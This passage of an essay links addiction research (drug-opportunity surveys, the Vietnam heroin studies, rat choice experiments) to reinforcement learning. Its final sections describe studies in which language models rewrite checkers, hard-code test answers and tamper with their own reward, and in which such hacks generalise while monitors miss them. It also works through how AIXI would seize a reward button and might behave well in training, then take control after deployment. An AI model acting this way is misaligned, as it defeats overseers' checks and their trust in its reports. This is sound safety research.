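These are memories, often of events years earlier, and the sample excludes people who tried an opioid once and stopped. Even so, the figures don't fit the idea that one overwhelming high causes addiction. Most of these people took a second dose after an unpleasant or disappointing first one, and for some the reason was probably other people. Peer pressure was the reason for first use for 22% of those who had no comfortable response and 8% of those who did.

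The growth in reported pleasure fits poorly with incentive sensitization, which doesn't require liking to increase, but there are ordinary explanations for it. The way people took the drug changed. About 5% of the whole group injected it the first time, compared with half after they became dependent. Relief from withdrawal could also feel like intense pleasure to someone who needs the next dose.

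### Drug cues in users and never-users

If cue responses come from learning, a picture of a crack pipe should affect a cocaine user but have little effect on someone who has never taken cocaine. In *Limbic Activation During Cue-Induced Cocaine Craving*, Childress and colleagues (1999) used PET scans to measure blood flow in the brains of 14 men who had used cocaine and been through detoxification, and six people who had never used it. Each watched one video about cocaine and one unrelated to drugs.

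During the cocaine video, the users felt craving. Their blood flow was higher than during the other video in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, two regions involved in emotion and motivation, and lower in the basal ganglia. The six people who had never used cocaine didn't show this pattern. In other regions, such as the visual cortex, the two groups responded alike, so the users weren't reacting more strongly to everything on the screen.

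*Prelude to Passion*, which studied responses to drug and sexual images that people didn't consciously see, gives the same explanation as the learning theories. Drug cues acquire their power the way Pavlov's bell did, so people who have never taken cocaine don't respond to cocaine cues.

In *A Neuromarker for Drug and Food Craving Distinguishes Drug Users from Non-Users*, Koban, Wager and Kober (2023) used a larger sample of 99 people across three brain-imaging studies. They trained an algorithm to predict from brain activity how strongly a person would report craving the drugs or food in a picture. The difference between its predictions for drug pictures and for food pictures separated drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy.

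The same pattern tracked craving for both drugs and food, which suggests that whatever produces craving is already present in people who have never used drugs, but is not connected to drugs.

Neither comparison followed the same people from before their first dose to after it. Users might have differed from non-users all along, for instance by reacting more strongly to anything they associate with pleasure. Such a difference is less likely to explain the specific response to cocaine cues, since people are unlikely to be born with a strong reaction to a crack pipe. Experiments on rats partly make up for the missing before-and-after data, because researchers can watch the dopamine response to a cocaine cue appear as the animals gain experience with the drug.

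In rats, the brain's response to drug cues also shifts with experience. According to Keiflin and Janak, after limited experience with cocaine, a cue triggers dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in predicting rewards. After long use, the response fades there and appears in the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits. Something similar may happen in people, since alcohol cues activate the lower part of the striatum more in light drinkers and the upper part more in heavy drinkers. So the first few doses may mainly teach a person what to expect from a drug, and the automatic habit of taking it may develop later.

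But in rats whose cocaine use had escalated over many days, the dopamine response to the cue was much smaller in both regions. Keiflin and Janak suggest that these signals matter most in the early stages of drug-seeking and may not be necessary to keep an addiction going.

### What a never-user does have

Someone who has never taken a drug can still feel drawn to it. Dopamine neurons respond to new and striking things even when nothing has ever linked them to a reward. Kakade and Dayan suggest that this response works as a *novelty bonus*, an extra quantity that makes unfamiliar things rewarding for their own sake. It enters the prediction error like this:

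δ(t) = r(t) + n(x(t), T) + v(t + 1) − v(t)

The bonus, n, depends on the situation x(t) and on how many times, T, the learner has met it. In one simulation, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so a bonus of 1 at the first encounter falls to 0.5 at the second, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.04 at the twenty-fifth. A learner with this bonus will plan to reach unfamiliar places and find out what is there. An entropy bonus is cruder because it applies whether or not the result is new.

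A novelty bonus would make accepting a little more attractive to the woman whose friend offers her cocaine at a party, because she has never tried it. It would contain no information about what cocaine does, so an unfamiliar dessert might attract her in a similar way. But the bonus could be enough to get her to take the first dose. Kakade and Dayan warn that novelty bonuses can be dangerous because they distort the reward the learner is pursuing, and they mention reports of artificial agents searching too much as a result.

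In the study from Xi'an, about 56% of the patients gave curiosity as their reason for first use, compared with 17% who mentioned peer pressure and 16% who mentioned some kind of trouble. Curiosity involves much more than a burst of dopamine, so these answers don't confirm the theory, but they suggest that many first doses are exploration in the ordinary sense of the word.

Someone who has never used a drug may also respond to it because it resembles something they already enjoy. Monkeys' dopamine neurons fire briefly when the animal sees a door that looks like the one with food behind it. Kakade and Dayan attribute this to uncertainty. If the door seems equally likely to have a reward of 1 or nothing behind it, the monkey's expected reward jumps to 0.5. When the monkey recognizes that it is the wrong door, the expected reward drops back to zero and the neurons briefly fire below their resting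 rate. Someone who has had many good evenings with alcohol could react similarly to a first offer of cocaine, because the friends, the music and the mood are familiar predictors of a good time.

The never-user learned from the alcohol and company on those evenings, so this response doesn't violate the exploration condition. The response does mean that the chance of a first dose depends partly on rewards the person has already had. That chance also depends on what they have heard about the drug, which can put them off it or make them want to try it.

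## How much of human restraint is lack of exposure

People can become dependent on a drug only if they have a chance to take it and do so. Most people never become dependent on any illegal drug, and survey data show roughly how many never had the chance, how many had it but didn't take the drug, and how many took it without becoming dependent. *Dependence* here means the psychiatric diagnosis, which is based on symptoms such as withdrawal, needing larger doses, and failed attempts to cut down.

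### Three rates and how to compare them

The *opportunity rate*, o, is the share of people who ever have an exposure opportunity. The *uptake rate*, u, is the share of those people who take the drug at least once. The *dependence rate*, d, is the share of people who take the drug and later become dependent on it. Multiplying the three gives the share of the whole population that becomes dependent:

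P = o × u × d

Suppose 25% of people ever have a chance to take a drug, 50% of those people take it, and 20% of those who take it become dependent. P, the share of all people who become dependent, is then 2.5%. Out of 1,000 people, 750 never have a chance to take the drug, 125 have a chance but never take it, 100 take it without becoming dependent, and 25 become dependent.

In this example, 750 of the 975 people who avoided dependence, or 77%, never had the opportunity. That share overstates the effect of lack of opportunity because it attributes each person's restraint only to the first barrier that stopped them, and most of those 750 people would have avoided dependence anyway. If all 1,000 had the chance and the other two rates stayed the same, 100 would become dependent and 900 would not.

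Logarithms remove this advantage, because they turn the product into a sum:

−ln P = −ln o − ln u − ln d

Each barrier's share of the restraint is its term divided by the total. In the example, the terms are 1.39, 0.69 and 1.61, which add up to 3.69. Lack of opportunity therefore accounts for about 38% of the restraint, declining the drug for 19%, and avoiding dependence after use for 44%. A barrier that halves the number of people remaining has the same share wherever it comes in the sequence. An opportunity rate of 25% amounts to two halvings and an uptake rate of 50% to one, so lack of opportunity has twice the share of declining the drug.

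The headcount shows where people stopped, while the logarithms are better for comparing the strength of the barriers. Neither measure explains why someone stopped. Someone who turns down cocaine has also never experienced its reward, so lack of exposure, as the exploration condition defines it, covers both people who never had the chance to try it and people who declined. In the example, these two groups make up 90% of the people who avoided dependence, and the two corresponding barriers account for 56% of the restraint when measured by logarithms.

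### Figures for cannabis, cocaine and heroin

The most detailed figures on opportunity come from the US National Household Surveys on Drug Abuse. *Comparative epidemiology of initial drug opportunities and transitions to first use* (Van Etten and Anthony, 1999) estimates from the 1979 to 1994 surveys that 51% of residents had had a chance to try marijuana, 23% cocaine and 5% heroin.

Van Etten and Anthony (2001), in *Male-Female Differences in Transitions from First Drug Opportunity to First Use*, broke down by age and sex the answers that 87,915 people gave from 1991 to 1993. Interviewers asked people at what age they first had a chance to try each drug if they had wanted to, and at what age they first used it. People filled in their own answer sheets, to make it easier to admit to drug use.

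Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues estimated dependence rates from a different national survey, which interviewed people twice. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), they estimated that 8.9% of cannabis users, 20.9% of cocaine users, 22.7% of alcohol users and 67.5% of nicotine users would become dependent at some point in their lives. They gave no estimate for heroin. An older survey analysis by Anthony, Warner and Kessler, *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (1994), put the rate for heroin at about 23%.

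The table combines these figures for people aged 30 to 44. Most of them were past the age when people usually get their first chance to try each drug, which averaged 16 for marijuana, 18 for heroin and 19 for cocaine. The dependence rates are for both sexes together.

| Drug and group | Opportunity rate | Uptake rate | Dependence rate | Become dependent | Credit to lack of opportunity | Credit to declining | Credit to avoiding dependence after use |
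| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannabis, men | 80% | 75% | 9% | 5.3% | 8% | 10% | 82% |
| Cannabis, women | 66% | 71% | 9% | 4.2% | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| Cocaine, men | 46% | 57% | 21% | 5.5% | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| Cocaine, women | 29% | 55% | 21% | 3.4% | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| Heroin, men | 13% | 24% | 23% | 0.7% | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Heroin, women | 5% | 30% | 23% | 0.4% | 53% | 21% | 26% |

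How much of people's restraint comes from lack of exposure depends heavily on the drug. Lack of exposure explains little of why men in this group avoided dependence on cannabis. About 60% of the men had tried it, and by these figures so had more than half of those who were not dependent on it.

Heroin is the opposite case. About 97% of the men and 98% of the women had never taken it. In the logarithmic breakdown, lack of opportunity and declining an opportunity together account for about 70% of the restraint among men and 74% among women, compared with about half for cocaine. But even among the men, 78% of those who weren't dependent on cocaine had never tried it, so counting people makes lack of exposure look much more important than the logarithmic breakdown does.

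### How far to trust the table

Different dependence rates would change the table only slightly for cannabis and cocaine. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, quotes Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' estimates that 14.8% of cocaine users and 5.9% of cannabis users become dependent within ten years of first use. The cocaine estimate would raise the share credited to men avoiding dependence after use from 54% to 59%. *Challenging the “Inoffensiveness” of Regular Cannabis Use* cites a higher estimate for cannabis, one user in six or seven, which would lower the men's share for that drug from 82% to about 79%.

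The heroin rows are much less certain. Household surveys leave out people in prison and hospital and those who have died of overdoses, many of whom are or were dependent on heroin. If half of all heroin users became dependent, avoiding dependence after use would account for only about 17% of restraint among men, and lack of exposure for 83%.

Newer figures exist for prescription opioids. Parker and Anthony (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence on extra-medical use of prescription pain relievers*, studied Americans aged 12 to 21 who had started taking prescription painkillers without a prescription, or in ways their doctor had not intended. Depending on age, 2.4% to 7.4% of them became dependent on opioids within 12 months. So in every age group, more than nine in ten new users were not dependent after their first year, although some would have become dependent later.

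Figures from addiction clinics give a very different impression. Zhu and colleagues studied patients in Xi'an who had all become dependent on opioids. Of the 394 whose onset of dependence could be dated, 379 had become dependent within 360 days of first using an opioid. This figure measures how quickly dependence develops in people who become dependent, not how often opioid use leads to dependence.

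A further difficulty is that the opportunity figures are more than thirty years old. The drugs people come across have changed a great deal since then, particularly with the spread of illegal fentanyl. The rates also varied widely between generations at the time. Only about 10% of men aged 45 and over had ever had a chance to try cocaine, compared with 46% of those aged 30 to 44. The older men were probably not born with a different resistance to cocaine, so the opportunity rate probably depends a lot on when and where someone grew up.

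### Why men use more drugs than women

The difference between men and women is the best evidence in these surveys that lack of exposure explains some human restraint. Men use more illegal drugs than women, and a natural guess is that women are more cautious when offered one.

Van Etten, Neumark and Anthony (1999), in *Male-female differences in the earliest stages of drug involvement*, compared men and women using survey answers from 131,226 people. In every survey year, men were more likely than women to have had an opportunity to use a drug, but men and women were about equally likely to use one once they had the chance. The pattern held when Van Etten and Anthony compared the sexes within age groups, ethnic groups, regions, and types of town. Men had significantly more opportunities in 53 of 56 comparisons, while the likelihood of using a drug when given the chance differed significantly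 in only seven of 56.

Among people aged 30 to 44, about 26% of the men and 16% of the women had used cocaine. On a logarithmic scale, opportunity accounts for about 92% of that difference and uptake for 8%.

Someone who looked only at drug use could easily have mistaken a difference in exposure for a difference in character. The difference in exposure explains why men use drugs more than women, but it explains little about why most people in both groups are not dependent. The finding also doesn't explain why women had fewer opportunities to use drugs. Some may have avoided the places where people offer them.

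### The people who take up a drug

The calculation assumes each rate would stay the same in a different group of people, but people who start using drugs are not a random sample. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* cites a study in which adults were more likely to start using illegal drugs over three years if they had a history of childhood abuse, a family history of substance problems, a mood or personality disorder, or an existing problem with alcohol or nicotine. Among people who had already used cannabis or cocaine, those with more education and income were less likely to become dependent, and unmarried people were more likely to.

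If people who are prone to dependence are also more likely to start using drugs, the table's 20.9% for cocaine overstates how many abstainers would become dependent if they tried it once. Some of the restraint now attributed to lack of exposure would then be due to whatever makes abstainers less vulnerable.

Genes may play a part in dependence. Zhu and colleagues found that patients with one variant of a dopamine-receptor gene took longer to go from first use to dependence. At any given moment, their risk of becoming dependent was about a third lower. The result comes from one sample of patients, and earlier findings of this kind have often failed to replicate. Still, biology could clearly affect the dependence rate independently of people's values.

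Opportunities to use drugs are not random either. In 2002, Fernando Wagner and James Anthony reported that young people who had used marijuana were more likely to get a chance to use cocaine, and more likely to take it when they did. They thought that drug-seeking could explain only part of the connection. Anthony applied the findings to school programmes that teach children to refuse drugs, saying that "no one 'just says no' unless the drug is offered to them" (Reuters Health, *Opportunity May Be Behind 'Gateway Drug' Effect*).

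Whether people start using a drug seems to depend on the company they keep as well as on opportunity. For *It's just what's around these days* (2025), Sibley, Colston and colleagues interviewed 30 people in North Carolina who used opioids. One woman said nothing was going wrong in her life when she first tried heroin. Her friends were using it, she found out her boyfriend was too, and she wanted to fit in. A 71-year-old man had used nothing but alcohol until he started freebasing cocaine at 42. A third person doubted he would have started taking Percocet, an opioid painkiller, if the people around him hadn't been taking it.

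These accounts fit the idea that many people stay away from a drug because nobody near them uses it. But all 30 people were already using drugs. An interviewer who spoke to their old friends might have found many who went to the same parties and turned the drugs down.

Faulty memory may also lead the surveys to overstate how much restraint comes from lack of opportunity. Of the men aged 30 to 44 who had used cocaine, about three-quarters gave the same age for their first chance and their first use. Perhaps people usually decide when they first get the chance, or perhaps they remember the night they first took cocaine and forget earlier nights when they could have. People who never used it may have forgotten their chances altogether, especially if they had no interest in it. The surveys would then record their refusals as a lack of opportunity.

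### Why people say they abstain

A refusal may come from fear, commitment to something else, or lack of interest. *Saying No to Marijuana* (Terry-McElrath, O'Malley and Johnston, 2008) examined the reasons American high-school seniors gave between 1977 and 2005 for not using marijuana or for having stopped. The most common were worries about psychological and physical harm, and not wanting to get high.

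These answers don't clearly fit either explanation of restraint. Someone worried about brain damage has learned something about the drug without taking it, and wants to protect their brain. Not wanting to get high could reflect a firm view about how to live, or very little thought at all. Students who had never had a chance to use marijuana could also give a reason for not using it, even though the lack of a chance would have been enough to stop them.

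Changes over time are more informative than stated reasons. Cocaine use among American high-school seniors fell by about half in the late 1980s. *Explaining the Recent Decline in Cocaine Use among Young Adults* (Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley, 1990) showed that students did not think the drug had become harder to get, but more of them thought it was dangerous and disapproved of using it. This change came soon after two well-known young athletes died from cocaine in 1986.

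The association doesn't prove that the new beliefs caused the decline, since students who use less cocaine may find it easier to call it dangerous. But lack of opportunity can't easily explain a fall in use while availability held steady. Uptake can also rise. Van Etten and Anthony found that, between 1990 and 1994, people with a chance to use an illegal drug became more likely to take it, particularly hallucinogens.

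Declining therefore accounts for less than a third of restraint in every row of the table, but that share can change. In a population where almost everyone already has the opportunity, a change in the uptake rate could matter far more than any further change in opportunity.

### Heroin among US soldiers in Vietnam

The surveys can only compare people who had a chance to use drugs with people who did not, and these may be different kinds of people. The army sent young men from many backgrounds to Vietnam, where large numbers of them could buy cheap and very pure heroin in 1970 and 1971. Robins, Davis and Nurco (1974), in *How permanent was Vietnam drug addiction?*, saw this as an opportunity to study drug use when drugs are readily available to people of all kinds.

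The White House's drug-policy chief, Jerome Jaffe, asked Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to find out what happened to the men when they came home. According to *What the infamous heroin study said*, an essay on her work, about 900 of some 14,000 returned men took part. Robins deliberately included many who had tested positive for drugs when they left Vietnam, and corrected for this in her estimates. Her team interviewed the men 8 to 12 months after their return and asked for urine samples. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1977, reprinted 1998) describes a second round of interviews with 617 of the men in late 1974.

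Almost half of the soldiers had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that 34% had tried heroin and that 20% of all the soldiers had symptoms of heroin dependence. Robins also reported that about 85% of the men had been offered heroin there. These figures give the three rates, which the table compares with those for American men aged 30 to 44 two decades later.

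| | Men aged 30–44, early 1990s | Soldiers in Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunity rate | 13% | 85% |
| Uptake rate | 24% | 40% |
| Dependence rate | 23% | 59% |
| Become dependent | 0.7% | 20% |

Dependence was about 28 times as common among the soldiers as among the civilians. On a logarithmic scale, the higher opportunity rate accounts for about 57% of the difference, the higher uptake rate for 15%, and the higher rate of dependence among users for 28%. If every soldier had a chance to take heroin, opportunity would account for about 62%. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions, having symptoms of dependence is not quite the same as having a diagnosis, and a few of the civilians had probably served in Vietnam themselves.

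Access to heroin evidently had a large effect. It also seems to have changed how many people with access tried the drug and how many users became dependent, two rates that the calculation assumes will stay the same. A soldier who tried heroin could easily afford to take it again the next day, and he was bored or frightened, far from home, and surrounded by other users. Multiplying 85% by the civilian rates of 24% and 23% would have predicted that about 5% of soldiers would become dependent, a quarter of the real figure.

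If Robins's figure for offers is right, about 51% of the soldiers still turned down a drug that was cheap, easy to get and common among their friends. ISSUP's *Vietnam veterans studies*, a summary from a society of addiction professionals, notes that the men who used heroin were more likely to have grown up in large cities, had less education, and come from families with a history of drug use or crime.

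### What happened when the soldiers came home

Many officials expected a wave of heroin addiction when the soldiers returned. According to Hall and Weier, 10% of the men used heroin in their first year home, but only 1% of all returning soldiers became addicted again. That is about 5% of the men who had been dependent in Vietnam, the figure Robins gave. She reported that 12% of those previously dependent men relapsed at some point in the first three years.

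These figures are remarkably low. In the US treatment trial described earlier, more than half of the patients in each group relapsed within 24 weeks, despite taking medication. But people in treatment are a selected group too. Most have already failed to stop by themselves, whereas Robins followed men who would never have appeared at a clinic.

Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get at home, so lack of opportunity can't explain why many stayed off it. Lack of experience can't explain it either, since these men had all the drug-driven learning a user could have. Robins and colleagues found that about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam took heroin again after their return, but only 12% relapsed into addiction, or about one in four of those who used it again.

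It is less clear what did keep them from relapsing, because so much had changed at once. Heroin at home was expensive and weak, so people usually injected it, whereas most soldiers had smoked it. Friends and family disapproved. The men had also left behind the war and the cues in Vietnam that would normally have set off craving. Any of these changes could have been enough for some of the men, so they could have stayed clean for reasons that had little to do with their values.

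Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, argues that the veterans recovered because the government offered them treatment on demand, methadone, medical follow-up and support from other veterans, and because their surroundings changed. Treatment probably helped some of them, but few of the men who had been addicted received any, so it can't explain most of the recoveries. The change of surroundings is a more plausible part of the explanation because everyone experienced it.

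A very few soldiers did stay dependent, and ISSUP reports that most of them had used illegal drugs before they joined the army. *Vietnam-Era Drug Problems Last for Decades, Study Finds* (PsychiatryOnline, 2001) describes a follow-up study in which some men of that generation still had drug problems in middle age. The study included men who had never served in Vietnam, so the war was not the only source of lasting problems.

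One soldier in five developed symptoms of dependence in Vietnam, within a tour that usually lasted a year. This would be surprising if most people had values strong enough to protect them anywhere. But exposure doesn't seem to be enough to produce a lasting takeover either, because many more of those men should then have relapsed when they could buy heroin at home.

### Rats that could choose something else

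Animal experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides which animals receive the drug. In most of the experiments in which rats readily pressed a lever for cocaine, the rats had little else to do in the cage. Those results are therefore weaker evidence that exposure is enough than they seemed for decades.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. Choosing one meant giving up the other until the next trial. The rats could try both rewards, and 94% came to prefer the sweet drink.

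Larger doses of cocaine did not change the rats' preference for saccharin. Neither did a long history of taking cocaine, even in rats whose intake had escalated, which researchers treat as a sign of addiction. The result was the same when sugar replaced saccharin. Cantin and colleagues later analyzed several years of such experiments in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) and found that fewer than 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use preferred cocaine.

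The animals had full exposure to a powerful drug and no career or family to lose, yet an available alternative was enough to restrain most of them. But several later experiments show that the result is less general than it first appears.

One problem is that a sweet taste is immediate, while injected cocaine takes several seconds to reach the brain and longer to have its full effect. Canchy and colleagues (2021) found that rats shifted towards cocaine when the sweet drink was delayed too (*Pharmacokinetics Trumps Pharmacodynamics During Cocaine Choice*). The rats' original preference for the sweet drink may therefore reflect how strongly they discount delayed rewards more than how much they value cocaine.

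The rats were also usually sober when they chose. In *Choosing Under the Influence* (2016), Vandaele and colleagues put the trials closer together, so that the rats were still feeling the last dose when they next chose. The rats then chose cocaine much more often, probably in part because cocaine suppresses the appetite for sweet things. Similarly, a person who is still feeling one line of cocaine may find a second harder to refuse than the first.

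Greater exposure to heroin, unlike cocaine, made rats much more likely to prefer the drug to the sweet drink. When Lenoir and colleagues repeated the experiment with heroin in 2013, only 11% of rats with little experience of it preferred it, compared with 51% of those with the heaviest past use.

Rhesus monkeys have done far worse than the rats. In *Choice Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (Aigner and Balster, 1978), monkeys chose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes, day and night, for eight days. They chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. They could take dose after dose without a break, so the result fits the rats' behaviour when their choices came close together. A good alternative can protect an animal that has experienced a drug, but how well it does so depends on the drug, the dose schedule and how soon the alternative arrives.

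### The exception of nicotine

Dependence requires exposure, but exposure is usually not enough to cause it. Roughly four in five people who try cocaine or drink alcohol, and about nine in ten who try cannabis, never become dependent on the drug.

Nicotine is the clearest exception, at 67.5%, although that figure overstates the risk from a first cigarette. The survey that Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used counted people as cigarette smokers only after about 100 cigarettes, and many people who try smoking stop long before that. Anthony, Warner and Kessler counted everyone who had ever used tobacco and found that about a third had become dependent. In the later survey, half of the nicotine cases took about 27 years or more to appear, compared with about four years for cocaine, so a count of young smokers would miss many who later become dependent.

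Under ordinary conditions, most people exposed to most drugs do not become dependent. Heroin can be an exception. More than half of the soldiers who tried it in Vietnam developed symptoms of dependence, compared with about a quarter of users in an American household survey.

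## How a reward can be pursued without having been experienced

Someone who has never taken heroin can't be dependent on it, but they can still decide to buy some. Reinforcement needs a sample, because reward can only strengthen what the learner has already done. Pursuit doesn't need one. A learner can go after a source of reward it has never used because it learned something similar, because it predicts what the source would provide, or because it already wants what it expects to find there. (Hints, reflection and messages from other agents can also lead to a first attempt, as the work on base rates showed.)

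The exploration condition is a rule about reinforcement, so none of this necessarily contradicts it. But the more ways an agent can come to pursue a reward it hasn't experienced, the less protection the condition gives.

### Hacks that training never rewarded

A network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so an update that strengthens one behaviour also changes the probability of others. Suppose training raises the probability of one hack from 1 in 1,000 to 99%, an increase of about 11.5 in its logit, and 40% of that increase comes from parameters that affect a second hack equally. The second hack's logit then rises by 4.6, which multiplies its odds by about 100. If its probability was 1 in 10,000, it is now about 1 in 100, even though the hack has never appeared in a rollout. If later training rewards it, the 1/p rule implies that it will spread in roughly a hundredth of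 the time it would otherwise have taken.

*Countdown-Code* tests this. In the Countdown game, a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives a file with the problem and a file with the function that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can solve the problem, rewrite the check so that anything passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. Because the arithmetic is easy to verify, the experimenters could count hacks exactly.

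The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the others with supervised learning on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these solutions (roughly 190) were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked.

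Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters now reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked. When the experimenters removed the hacks from the supervised data and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems without hacking. In a separate test on smaller models, with the dataset fixed at 2,000 solutions, hacking started later when 5% of the solutions were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

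The larger models didn't need to find the hack because o4-mini had already found it. The 7-billion-parameter model copied the form of o4-mini's hack, and nearly all of its own hacks rewrote the check. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack without demonstrations always changed the target instead. So the exploration condition holds here, but another model can supply the first sample.

The next test involved a hack that Countdown training had never rewarded. The experimenters gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and showed them up to three of each problem's tests. Another language model looked for solutions that hard-coded the answers to those tests. One problem was to find a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, and the visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. A trained model wrote a function that returned 1 for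 every number.

Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The odds of a hack rose about 17-fold and 20-fold, respectively.

These rates include the effect of the supervised phase. The two stages' effects are easier to separate in Qwen3-8B, whose rate was still 3% after the supervised phase and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. The other two models already hard-coded answers occasionally before any of this training, so the training amplified an existing behaviour.

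The rate counts only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it would rise if training made a model worse at honest programming, even if the number of hacks stayed the same. However, penalising hacks during Countdown training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which suggests that learning to hack caused much of the increase. The prompts for both tasks also told the model that it would be rewarded only if the tests passed, so the two tasks were more alike than arithmetic and programming usually are.

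Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the models went on to use new hacks in new environments, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly. *Countdown-Code* notes that most of the demonstrations in Taylor's dataset were deliberately chosen hacks. The study is therefore good evidence that hacking can generalise, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen by accident.

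The survey also describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks, each easier to exploit in serious ways than the last. Models that learned the milder exploits were more likely to use the later ones. In some cases, the models tampered with their own reward without being trained to do so, which is about as close as language models have come to wireheading through generalisation alone.

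Reward hacking can transfer between behaviours that have little in common on the surface. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to exploit flawed rewards through code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detectors transferred much less well between these two areas. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.55 to 0.62 when the transfer involved code gaming, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers. A monitor built to detect a known hack could therefore miss another hack that the model's training has also made more common.

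Generalisation is consistent with the exploration condition, because the untried hack becomes more likely through rewards or demonstrations for something else. But it means developers can't assume that a hack absent from every rollout is as unlikely after training as it was before. The amount of transfer varies a great deal. EleutherAI's Qwen models seemed to carry little from one exploit to the next, and Yudelson and Ivanov found no general drive to maximise reward in their models.

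### Planning towards an untried reward

An agent using value iteration can cross the world to reach cocaine because the programmer has specified where the cocaine is and how much reward it brings. A *model-based* learner can acquire similar information itself by learning to predict the results of its actions. It then uses those predictions to compare plans before acting.

The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its experiences and discards those that don't fit what it has observed. It gives the remaining programs more weight the shorter they are, then chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward. In simplified form,

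value of a plan = Σ w(q) × R(q, plan)

The sum runs over the remaining programs q. R(q, plan) is the total reward that program q predicts for the plan, and the weight w(q) is proportional to 2^(−length of q in bits). No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which programmers press a button to reward AIXI when it does something they like. AIXI would try to take control of the button, because that would bring more reward than finding out what the programmers want.

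Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step for honest work. It has never pressed the button. Programs with a total weight of 10% predict that pressing it would earn 1 per step, and the other 90% predict that it would earn nothing. Pressing the button for all 1,000 steps has an expected value of 100, far below the 500 for honest work. But AIXI could press it once and go back to work if nothing happened:

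0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (999 × 0.5) ≈ 550

So AIXI tries the button. Under these assumptions, trying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 1 in 1,000. The reward, however large, would not make a policy-gradient learner more likely to press the button if the learner had never pressed it.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt wastes only one step. If the programmers would switch AIXI off in response, trying the button would be worth only 100, so AIXI would keep working. *Embedded Agency* warns that such restraint may be temporary, because an agent could behave as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment.

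Doubt about whether a reward hijack will work does little to deter an agent when the possible reward is enormous. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward it perceives is about 10¹⁶. Even if the agent gave this only a one-in-a-billion chance of working, the expected reward would be about 10 million per step.

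AIXI doesn't break the exploration condition either, because reinforcement doesn't cause its first press of the button. But the condition has almost no bearing on whether AIXI makes that first press. AIXI still needs some experience, since it works out what produces reward from the rewards it has already received for other things.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real systems. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people can easily see how tampering with a reward function would produce more reward, so nothing in principle prevents an advanced system designed to maximise reward from seeing it too. Seth Herd expects any highly capable artificial agent to plan, as people do when a decision is important.

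Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward, but he doesn't think it is a realistic model of trained systems. In a note added in 2023, he restricts his essay to model-free methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which train networks that don't have to predict reward to act. He expects to reach similar conclusions about many model-based learners, and suggests that the important difference may be how much of an agent's computation is search done while acting.

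Herd takes the restriction more seriously than Turner does, and argues that it leaves out the systems that people worry about most.

Herd's argument is missing a step. Planning lets an agent find an untried source of reward, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent want it. Imagine two cleaning robots that both predict that pressing a button would maximize their reward. One compares plans by how much reward it would receive, so it presses the button. The other compares them by how much rubbish would end up in the bin, which pressing the button wouldn't increase.

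Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to design an agent more like the second robot. The agent treats reward as evidence about a *utility function*, a ranking of outcomes, which it then tries to satisfy. A constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with the evidence. *Embedded Agency* cautions that a learning process of this general kind is difficult to specify without causing other problems.

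Ordinary training doesn't let developers choose between the two robots so directly. Because of pretraining on text, language models can have reward-directed thoughts early in reinforcement learning, and training might then reinforce those thoughts. In 2025, Turner conceded that he had not understood this in 2022.

The text that models learn from contains many discussions of tests, graders and loopholes, so a model may sometimes reason about what a checker will accept before it has ever earned a reward. If that reasoning leads to a hack that earns a reward, the update strengthens the reasoning as well as the hack. The same reasoning could then produce a different hack for the next checker. Exploration would still have to produce the reasoning, but it wouldn't have to find each hack separately by chance.

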